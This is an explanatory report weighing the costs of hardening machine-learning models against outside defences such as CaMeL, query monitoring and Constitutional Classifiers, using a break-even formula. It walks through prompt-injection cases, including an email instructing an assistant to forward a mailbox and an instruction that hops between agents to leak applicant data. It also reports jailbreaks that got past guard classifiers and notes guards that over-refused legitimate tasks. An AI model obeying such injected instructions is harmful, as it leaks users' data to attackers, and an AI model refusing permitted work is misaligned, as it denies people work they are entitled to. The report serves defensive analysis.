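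These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they don't apply to every organisation. Raff and colleagues regard banks, governments and companies that supply models to others as much more likely targets. They also expect the risk to grow, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as organisations improve their ordinary security.

### Agents and the Binance theft

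Neither review covers prompt injection. The 88 papers date from before 2022, and none of the eight cases involves hidden instructions to a language model. Some of the reasons for expecting few attacks on classifiers are weaker for agents. An outsider needs expertise and usually a substitute model to evade a classifier with gradients, but only has to write an email to attack the bank's email assistant. If attackers prefer easy methods, they should be more willing to try prompt injection than gradient-based evasion. But they can also send the employee an ordinary phishing email, which may remain easier than prompt injection.

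On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that involved both people and an AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report on the attack. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who else worked on the team. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and got the engineer to download a coding test containing malware.

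On October 20, the hackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets. In its first notice after the theft, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked.

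This description of the AI tool's role fits two different attacks. The hackers may have used the tool with the engineer's access, so that their requests looked like a legitimate user's. Training the tool to ignore instructions hidden in documents would not have stopped them. Alternatively, they may have planted instructions for the tool to find while it was working for someone else. This would be prompt injection, which hardening might have prevented. The first explanation seems more likely because the hackers already controlled an employee's computer, but Binance's account doesn't establish which happened. The company is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, and has promised an independent review.

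Most of the Binance theft required no AI, according to Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal lists familiar problems: the tampered software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy code. He says the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's own AI, and that this was the first large incident in which such use became public. Binance's response also focused on access. It rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026).

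### Rare, or rarely noticed?

Few attacks on models have been confirmed, possibly because such attacks are rare. Attackers have cheaper methods that work, and criminal businesses have little reason to pay for more elaborate ones. The phishing pages support this explanation, because their makers clearly wanted to evade a detector and still chose simple tricks.

Attacks on deployed models may be common but go unnoticed. When an evasion attack succeeds, the system records an ordinary prediction, such as that a file is harmless or a payment is genuine, so nobody has a reason to check it. Analysts who do find a suspicious input may be unable to tell whether it is a deliberate attack or an unusual case. A hijacked email assistant may leave equally little trace, because it sends messages from an employee's own account.

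Few organisations seem to be looking for attacks on their models. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most didn't know how they would respond to such an attack, and only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The companies might have been unprepared because they had seen few attacks, but companies that don't look for attacks will also detect few.

Victims and employees can also have reasons not to report attacks. Segal points out that an engineer who ran a malicious coding test on a work laptop can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but expects such reports to arrive late at any company that hasn't promised to let people make them without punishment.

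For gradient-based evasion of ordinary classifiers, rarity is the better explanation because it fits what attackers were seen to do. The case for rarity is weaker for attacks in general, because the phishing study could find only attacks that left the detector with a borderline score, so it doesn't measure how many fooled the detector completely. For prompt injection, these sources give little support to either explanation, and an organisation would do better to measure its own attack rate.

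### Measuring the rate with an audit

Raff and colleagues recommend random audits for all organisations that use a model, even those not worried about attacks. Auditors carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions and count the errors. Every successful evasion is an error, so an upper limit on the error rate is also an upper limit on the rate of successful evasion.

Suppose that a share q of the payments approved by the imaginary bank are fraudulent. The chance that a random sample of n approved payments contains no fraud is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit on q after a sample with no fraud in it:

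q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If the bank checks 3,000 approved payments with the cardholders and finds no fraud, it can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of approved payments are fraudulent. But it approves almost a million payments a day, so nearly 1,000 of them could still be fraudulent.

A larger sample gives a tighter limit. The bank's classifier misses 200 frauds a day, so a sample of 30,000 approved payments would contain about six. Finding six puts the upper limit on missed fraud at about 0.04 percent, or 400 payments a day. That includes frauds the classifier missed without anyone trying to fool it. If investigators study all six and find no deliberate evasion, the upper limit on evasion falls to about 0.01 percent, or 100 payments a day. This assumes that they can recognise evasion when they see it, which the phishing study suggests is difficult.

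A hundred payments a day would still be a tenth of all the fraud the bank faces. Random audits are inefficient when the harmful cases are this rare. The bank can do better by checking more payments from high-risk groups and correcting the totals for the uneven sampling. It can also wait for cardholders to dispute payments they didn't make, which reveals much of the missed fraud without an audit, though often weeks later.

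The auditors need evidence that the attacker hasn't also manipulated, so asking the cardholder works better than looking again at the features that misled the model. The result applies only to the sampled period, so it could miss a few days of heavy attacks by a gang that has discovered a new method. An audit of approved payments also doesn't count failed attacks, so the total number of attempts may be much higher than the limit.

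Auditors would compare a sample of the email assistant's actions with what employees had asked it to do. If they checked 1,000 actions and found nothing wrong, up to three in every thousand could still be the work of an attacker. The bank needs that rate to decide whether hardening is worth the cost, but the damage from each attack matters just as much. A theft like the one at Binance may depend on a few actions by an AI tool on a single day, and a random sample could easily miss them all.

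## Which defences outside the model compete with hardening it?

An organisation that hardens a model could instead spend the money on limiting who can reach it or what happens when it is wrong. These measures do not change the model's accuracy, but they have other drawbacks, mostly delay and lost function. Researchers have tested protective designs for language-model agents extensively, but the case for protecting ordinary classifiers this way rests mainly on reasoning and a few incidents.

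### Making a classifier harder to attack

A company can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can send inputs to its model. Raff and colleagues recommend such barriers if getting past them involves more effort or risk than fooling the model. The company can also reveal less in each response. Raff and colleagues suggest that the face-recognition company whose data leaked answer only "match" or "no match". The imaginary bank already limits its responses in a similar way, since a fraudster learns whether a payment went through but not its score.

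Raff and colleagues also suggest adding hand-written rules that are hard to subvert. A rule that declines payments above $1,000 limits the loss, but a fraudster can get round it by paying $999. A rule that asks cardholders to use a registered phone to confirm their first payment to any new merchant is harder to beat, because the fraudster doesn't have the phone. But that rule also interrupts honest customers. If 5 percent of the bank's million daily payments go to new merchants, and 2 percent of those customers give up, the bank loses 1,000 genuine payments a day. Hardening the model would cause the same number of errors if it lowered clean accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

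An attack takes time to build and may no longer work once the model has been retrained, so Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter. They cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attackers with full knowledge. Retraining gave Magika, Gmail's file-type detector, a similar advantage, but attackers could mostly undo it, and Google ended up adding a secret preprocessing step.

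To prevent poisoning, a company can attach a digital signature to each training record and its label. Any later change to either one invalidates the signature, and the company can return to the last good version of the data. An attacker would then have to corrupt the data before it is labelled or get hired as a labeller. The technology is standard, and most of the cost is in managing the keys. But signatures wouldn't stop the gang that makes strange payments from its own accounts and never disputes them, because the bank would sign those records as genuine.

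### Watching for suspicious queries

Each query in a long black-box attack may look harmless, so a monitor has to compare it with other queries from the same user or from all users. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who appears to live in France but sends queries in many language pairs, none of which include French. That customer may be copying the model.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from an attack on guard classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests to a language model. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack got past Anthropic's classifiers after about 660,000 queries, which cost about $330, and OpenAI's after about 800,000, which cost about $210. Those costs would not have stopped an attacker, but the institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not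 to ban. If half of the 660,000 queries had been flagged and Anthropic had banned each account after 50 flags, the attacker would have needed 6,600 accounts.

UK AISI therefore recommends looking for patterns across many queries, and expects that improving the classifiers alone would do little against this attack. The recommendation is plausible, but the attack ran without such monitoring, so it doesn't show how well monitoring would work. An attacker could also try to evade monitoring by spreading the queries over more accounts or a longer period.

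Monitoring is much less effective against attackers who need few queries. The winners of the 2021 phishing contest needed only 320, and a transfer attack may need just one. Monitoring also creates work when legitimate customers behave unusually, and it requires the provider to keep what users send, which some users object to. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's retention requirement would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

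### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Defenders of a language-model agent can assume that some injections will work, and can limit the damage they do. The simplest way is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. If the bank's assistant only has to summarise email, the bank can remove the assistant's permission to send email, so an injected instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect.

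Without its email tool, the assistant can't answer email for employees who want it to. If the bank keeps the tool, a general restriction on the assistant's network access won't help much because, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an injected instruction can still make the assistant leak data in a plausible email.

Alternatively, the bank can ask an employee to confirm each risky action. Suppose its assistants send 20,000 messages a day to outside addresses and each confirmation takes 15 seconds. Staff would spend 83 hours a day on confirmations, and many would probably start approving messages without reading them. If the bank asks only about messages to addresses the employee has never written to, and these are 5 percent of the total, the time falls to about four hours a day. An attacker who can use an address the employee has written to before would avoid the check.

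### One injected email under CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the user's instructions from the material the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. One language model plans the work without ever seeing outside material, while a second, quarantined model reads that material but cannot use tools.

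Suppose an employee asks the bank's assistant to summarise the day's emails from suppliers and send the summary to Maria in accounts. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to Maria.
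2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the emails and records that their text came from outside the bank. The planning model doesn't see the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails, including the hidden instruction, and writes a summary. Even if it tries to obey the instruction, it has no way to forward anything. The software records that the summary depends on outside text.
4. Before sending the summary, the software checks the recipient and the contents against the bank's policies. Maria is allowed to read supplier emails, so the message goes out.

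An injected instruction to forward the mailbox fails because the program has no step for doing so. Outside text can influence which of the planned steps the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

The attacker can still corrupt the summary. If the hidden text causes the quarantined model to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, Maria receives false information from a trusted colleague's assistant. A policy can limit the damage, for example by blocking automatic payments to any account number that came from an email, but someone has to think of that policy and write it.

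The protection can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants' details to a colleague. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both followed their original plans. But the summary contained the planted instruction, and the coordinator put the summary in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

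The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. They tested it with five language models on a benchmark that extends AgentDojo to groups of agents. The attack success rate was 12.9 percent with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The design that scored 0.2 percent had failed in the researchers' own demonstration, so a low average on a benchmark can hide a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

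### What the separation costs

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, also measured how much work agents still finish under CaMeL. The table gives percentages for three of the tested models.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, no defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
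| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but with it the two weaker models completed fewer than half as many tasks as without it, and GPT-5.4-mini completed about a third fewer. Even under attack, GPT-5.4-mini completed more of the users' tasks without CaMeL (62.2 percent) than with it (42.2 percent). On these figures, CaMeL would be a poor choice for a company that cares only about finished work, but it makes more sense where a single hijacking could be very expensive.

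The attacks in this test were fairly mild. On GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the benchmark's fixed ones. Only 1.8 percent of the adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, the same share as against GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL. But a stronger attacker might do much better against Haiku, whereas CaMeL's restriction on adding steps would still apply.

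Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL tended to lose less function with more capable models, and only a modest amount with the strongest. This makes sense because the planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the material the program will handle. The agents that PIPETTE trained on attacks kept almost all of their usefulness, but they are not guaranteed to resist a new kind of injection.

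A related design did even better against adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports an attack success rate of zero at every query limit tested. But the experiment gave the system ideal policies for each task. A real organisation would have to write its own policies, which would let attacks through if they were too loose or block work if they were too strict.

Liu and colleagues note that designs of this kind often restrict agents too much on complex tasks and are expensive to run because they add several layers of checks. They propose a small filter that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads a document. The filter takes out each sentence in turn and measures how much this changes a numerical representation of the user's request and the document. This lets it identify an instruction to transfer money as out of place in a hotel review.

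The researchers then adversarially trained the filter, partly on reworded injections. By changing the share of attacks in the training data, they could make it catch more injections or keep more harmless text. The best balance differed between fields such as banking and travel, so a company would have to tune the filter to its own work. A filter this small is much cheaper to harden than an agent, but it doesn't guarantee protection. The reworded injections were also weaker than those real adaptive attackers would write.

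### Guard classifiers and their public trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on guard classifiers. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of each kind. Software then translates them, rewords them and puts them into the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains one classifier on the resulting inputs and another on the outputs, along with many harmless examples. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop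 a response partway through.

This is a form of adversarial training applied to the guard, so Anthropic can update the guard without retraining the main model or risking its other abilities.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the test, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so this result is weak evidence about how a usable system would perform. The test also revealed an ordinary software bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

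A later version was practical. Compared with the unguarded model, it raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports a public trial held that February. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

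The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the trial, while in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them. The trial still showed that skilled people could break the system within a week.

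Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining failures to classifying inputs and outputs separately. An output in coded language can look harmless without the question that prompted it. They replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the whole exchange. The new classifier needed more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

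In the final version, a probe first checks every exchange. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. In the table, a high-risk flaw is one that let a single method get answers to more than five of the target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

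| Version | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The reduction in computing is large and well documented. If the earlier system added about as much computing as the 2025 version, the final system adds less than 1 percent. The evidence that the final system is also more secure is weaker. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. Even if the final system were no more secure, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance.

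Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, had found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table.

### What guards block by mistake

A guard with a low average refusal rate can still refuse many requests in particular fields. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to flag requests and sent the flagged ones to a less capable model. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who ran Agents' Last Exam, a test of long and difficult tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks.

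Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic first made the classifiers block almost every biology question so that it could release the model for other uses. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. The cybersecurity classifiers also block penetration testing, because Anthropic can't yet tell authorised testers from criminals.

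A classifier outside the model can be repaired quickly, but each repair can block some legitimate use. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of paid testing before its release. Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a narrower way round the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method revealed no ability unique to the model, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

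### Attacks that only a change to the model can stop

Defences outside the model work only if the organisation controls something between the attacker and the harm. The maker of an antivirus product has little control once an attacker has a copy. The attacker can disconnect it from the internet, so query limits and monitoring don't apply, and the maker can't protect a secret key or a set of rules inside it. The maker can still check files on its own servers, but offline detection depends on the model in the product, so that model has to withstand attacks.

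For agents, hardening matters most when the content of a response can itself cause harm. CaMeL prevents the quarantined model from forwarding the mailbox, but not from writing a false summary. The bank can have someone check the summary against the emails, but this takes up most of the time the summary saved. Otherwise, the bank needs a model that is better at ignoring hidden instructions.

Some tasks also require an agent to act on instructions from outside. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a client's latest email requests, a planning model that can't read the email can't write the program in advance. The bank can forbid such tasks or have an employee approve each step. If it wants the assistant to do them alone, the model has to judge which of the client's requests are reasonable, and limited permissions only reduce the damage when it judges wrongly.

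## When does hardening a model pay for itself?

Hardening pays for itself when the attacks it stops would have cost more than the extra training and the extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula and used it to argue that most companies shouldn't harden their models. The formula is helpful, but its result depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs and how many attacks hardening stops in practice.

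### The break-even formula

The formula compares the average cost of mistakes per prediction with and without hardening. It uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's clean accuracy.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- z is the clean accuracy lost through hardening.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary mistake.
- c_a is the cost of a successful attack.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its average cost per prediction is therefore

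c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p.

The hardened model makes mistakes at the slightly higher rate of 1 − A + z. The formula applies this rate to attacked inputs too, so an attacker does no better than chance errors would allow. The hardened model's average cost is

(1 − A + z) × [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p].

Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the terms they share gives

c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of the additional ordinary mistakes. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy at which hardening still breaks even:

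z* = p c_a A / (c_n(1 − p) + p c_a).

One of the published equations omits a factor of z, but the published example agrees with this result. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, z* is p × A. For a model that is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks on 1 percent of its predictions, z* is 0.95 percentage points. Ignoring training costs, the hardened model must therefore be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth building.

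Raff and colleagues also write that hardening helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula gives the opposite result because z* rises with A. An inaccurate model gets many attacked inputs wrong even after hardening, so it benefits less.

### How much worse is an attack than an ordinary mistake?

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume ordinary errors and successful attacks cost the same. If a lender's model wrongly approves an ordinary applicant, the borrower may repay anyway or a court may recover the money, but an attacker may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues suggest that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, which would make hardening worthwhile in some cases.

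The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that starts at 95 percent.

| Share of predictions that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

With attacks on one prediction in a thousand, a company could accept a loss of only 0.1 points at equal costs, but 8.6 points if an attack costs 100 times as much. The choice of cost ratio alone can therefore decide whether hardening pays for itself. The bottom right figure also shows a limit of the formula. However expensive attacks were, a company would hardly use a model that is wrong more than half the time and would look for another way to protect itself.

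The formula can also be solved for how common attacks must be before hardening is worthwhile. When Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained Gmail's file-type detector on changes of up to ten bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99 to 97 percent. If an attack cost the same as an ordinary mistake, that loss would be worth accepting only if more than about 1 file in 50 were an attack. If an attack cost 100 times as much, 1 file in 4,850 would be enough.

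The real ratio for Gmail could be even higher, because sending a harmless file to the wrong scanner probably does little damage, while a successful attack can deliver malware. But the formula applies only if hardening works, and it mostly didn't work on this detector.

### When hardening stops only some attacks

Suppose instead that a single attack succeeds with probability s₀ against the ordinary model and s₁ against the hardened one. The break-even loss becomes

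z* = p c_a(s₀ − s₁) / (c_n(1 − p)).

In the earlier example, attackers target 0.1 percent of the model's predictions, and each successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If hardening lowers the attacks' success rate from 90 to 50 percent, the acceptable loss is 4.0 points, less than half the 8.6 points in the table.

For the Gmail detector, s₀ − s₁ was close to zero against attackers who changed more bytes than the training covered, so hardening was not worth even a small loss of accuracy. Google's secret scrambling step barely reduced accuracy, so it is a good choice even if attacks are rare.

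The same reasoning gives very different answers for two other classifiers. Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware detector became slightly more accurate on ordinary files after training on realistic attacks, so z was negative and only the training cost counted against hardening. Serrano and colleagues' deepfake detectors did about as well on clean images after training as before, but attacks on unfamiliar material succeeded slightly more often, so hardening would be a mistake for that material at any attack rate.

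An attacker can send the same language-model agent hundreds of emails, so it is easier to count whole attack campaigns than single predictions. In tests of PIPETTE by He and colleagues, attackers with up to 248 tries per task hijacked one agent on 28 of 40 tasks before training and on 2 afterwards. The trained agent completed 90 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 91, a loss of about one percentage point.

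Suppose the imaginary bank's email assistants handle 20,000 tasks a day and each failure costs $5 of an employee's time. Losing one percentage point of reliability to hardening would cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If a leaked mailbox costs the bank $1 million and hardening cuts a campaign's chance of success from 70 to 5 percent, hardening saves an expected $650,000 per campaign. The bank would break even if it faced one campaign every 21 months.

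This estimate is rough. The measured loss of reliability is a difference of one task in 97, so the true loss could be zero or several percentage points. The 40 tasks were also known weak spots, and a stronger attacker would probably have hijacked the hardened agent more often. But the example shows why hardening can be worthwhile even for agents that are seldom attacked, since one hijacking can cost as much as many thousands of failed tasks.

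### False alarms and missed fraud

The bank's fraud classifier needs a more careful calculation, because its ordinary mistakes don't all cost the same. Suppose that 100 of the day's million payments are attempts to evade the classifier, and that hardening lowers their success rate from 90 to 50 percent. This would stop 40 frauds a day and, at $200 per fraud, save the bank $8,000.

Suppose hardening also lowers clean accuracy by 0.1 points, which means 1,000 more mistakes a day. If all of these are false alarms costing $5 each, the bank loses $5,000 a day but is still $3,000 a day better off. With an attack costing 40 times as much as a false alarm, the formula gives a break-even accuracy loss of 0.16 points, so hardening is still worthwhile.

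But if only 20 of the 1,000 extra mistakes are missed frauds, the total cost of the mistakes rises to $8,900 a day and hardening loses money. The bank should therefore count extra false alarms and extra missed frauds separately before using the formula, because clean accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

### Adding the cost of training

Training a hardened model costs more than training an ordinary one. Raff and colleagues call the difference the premium, D_R. It has to be recovered over all the predictions the model makes before it is next retrained. If there are N of them, hardening pays when

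D_R < N × [c_a p(s₀ − s₁) − c_n(1 − p)z].

The published version of this step has a sign error and compares the whole premium with the cost of a single prediction. The comparison makes sense only if D_R means the premium per prediction.

If the bank retrains every 91 days and hardening saves $3,000 a day, it can spend up to $273,000 more on each round of training. If the expression in brackets is negative, hardening isn't worthwhile, however small the training premium is.

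Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Adversarial training itself requires far less, about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training when it uses ten attack steps.

The difference matters for a mid-sized model. If the bank's classifier costs $10,000 to train, hardening pays for itself at a factor of 11, which adds $100,000, but not at a factor of 100, which adds $990,000. For a classifier that costs $100 to train, hardening would pay for itself even at a factor of 1,000.

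Hardening can multiply training costs by a factor in the hundreds if a company also uses a bigger network, much more data or attacks that are slow to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues took 45 seconds to produce each realistic malware example. A company should estimate these costs for its own model instead of relying on a general multiplier.

Staff may cost more than computing. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a data scientist who had worked for a defence intelligence agency estimated that an adequate defence would take three or four expensive experts and millions of dollars a year. This is one person's estimate, from a field with unusually capable enemies. But the bank's saving of $3,000 a day comes to only $1.1 million a year, so such a team would have to work on several models, not just one classifier, to pay for itself.

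*A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) suggests another measure, a model's training time divided by the average time an attacker needs to make it fail. If both sides rent the same hardware, this is also the ratio of their costs. For a model that takes ten hours to train and one second to fool, the ratio is 36,000.

The ratio is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it can't show whether hardening pays for itself. The defender trains once to protect millions of predictions, while the attacker may have to start again for each input. The ratio also leaves out how often attacks happen and what they cost. In experiments on small image collections, Meyers and colleagues found that newer, more powerful hardware shortened training, but that its cost in money and power far outweighed the small gains in accuracy.

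### How reliable are the estimates?

To apply their formula, Raff and colleagues sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. One type, extraction, covers both copying the model and recovering its training data.

| Attack | Black-box access | Grey-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
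| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company has been negligent. "Impractical" attacks require so much information that they would cost the attacker too much. "Solvable" attacks are possible, but the company can prevent them without a robust model. For example, it can protect the people in the training data with differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise to the model's answers. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model an important defence only against the two "realistic" kinds of evasion.

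Each cell of the original grid also gives ratings for the quantities in the formula. For evasion, the loss of accuracy is low with black-box access and medium with grey-box access. The training premium is large in both cases, and the cost of an attack ranges from low to high.

These ratings are judgements, and words like "low" are too vague for the calculation, because an attack share of 0.1 percent justifies ten times as much lost accuracy as one of 0.01 percent. The cost of an attack has the widest range and often decides the answer. The grid is a reasonable guide to which attacks to consider first, but it can't show that hardening won't pay for itself at a particular company.

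Some companies also differ greatly from the average company the grid describes. For example, the grid lists white-box evasion as impractical, but Google had published the parameters of Gmail's file-type detector.

The formula also compares hardening only with doing nothing. Suppose the company in the earlier example first adds a rule outside the model that blocks 80 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whether or not the model is hardened. The success rate falls from 90 to 18 percent for the original model and from 50 to 10 percent for the hardened one. Hardening now prevents 8 attacks in every 100 instead of 40, and the acceptable loss of accuracy drops from 4.0 to 0.8 points. A company should therefore work out what hardening would add to the cheaper protections it already has or plans to buy.

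### What attackers do next

The formula assumes a fixed number of attacks, but attackers may give up or try harder once the model changes. Suppose each attempt on the bank costs a fraudster $120 in stolen card details and effort, and a success brings in $200. At a 90 percent success rate, the fraudster makes an average of $60 per attempt. At 50 percent, the fraudster loses an average of $20 and has a reason to stop. If all the fraudsters stopped, hardening would prevent all 90 successful frauds a day instead of 40, and save the bank $18,000 a day.

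Suppose automation cuts the cost of an attempt to $20. The fraudster still makes $80 per attempt against the hardened model and may try twice as often. Of 200 attempts a day, 100 would succeed, more than before the bank hardened its classifier. The bank would still be better off than if it faced 200 attempts with the old model, but its losses would rise after it had paid for protection. It could discourage the extra attempts by blocking cards quickly, which makes each failure more expensive for the fraudster.

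Lower attack costs can strengthen or weaken the case for hardening. If attempts rose from 100 to 1,000 a day and the success rates stayed at 90 percent against the original model and 50 percent against the hardened one, hardening would prevent 400 frauds and save $80,000 a day. But attackers could also use automation to search for weaknesses in the hardened model. If they raised their success rate against it to 85 percent, hardening would prevent only 50 frauds and save $10,000 a day.

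There is little direct evidence of how automation has changed the number of attacks on models. In a Databarracks poll of 500 IT decision-makers, reported in CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*, 25 percent said their organisation had experienced an AI-driven attack, up from 12 percent in 2025. These figures cover attacks that use AI against any target, not just models, and most victims cannot reliably tell whether an attacker used AI.

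Official UK figures show no such jump. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, the same as a year earlier. Some interviewees thought phishing had become easier for attackers and more frequent. Phishing could have increased without changing the 43 percent, because a business counts only once however many phishing emails it receives.

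The survey doesn't cover anything after December 2025. The safest conclusion is that attempts have become cheaper, but the effect on p is unknown. A company that relies on an old estimate of p should check whether hardening would pay for itself if p were actually ten times higher.

### Why few companies harden their models

Interviews suggest that most companies have never calculated whether hardening would pay for itself, so the fact that few do it may not mean that it rarely pays. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had not heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release. None monitored their models for attacks, so they had no way to estimate p.

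Some had also misjudged how much access an attacker needs. One engineer believed that only someone who had broken deep into the company's systems could use adversarial examples. But the company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, and such black-box access can be enough.
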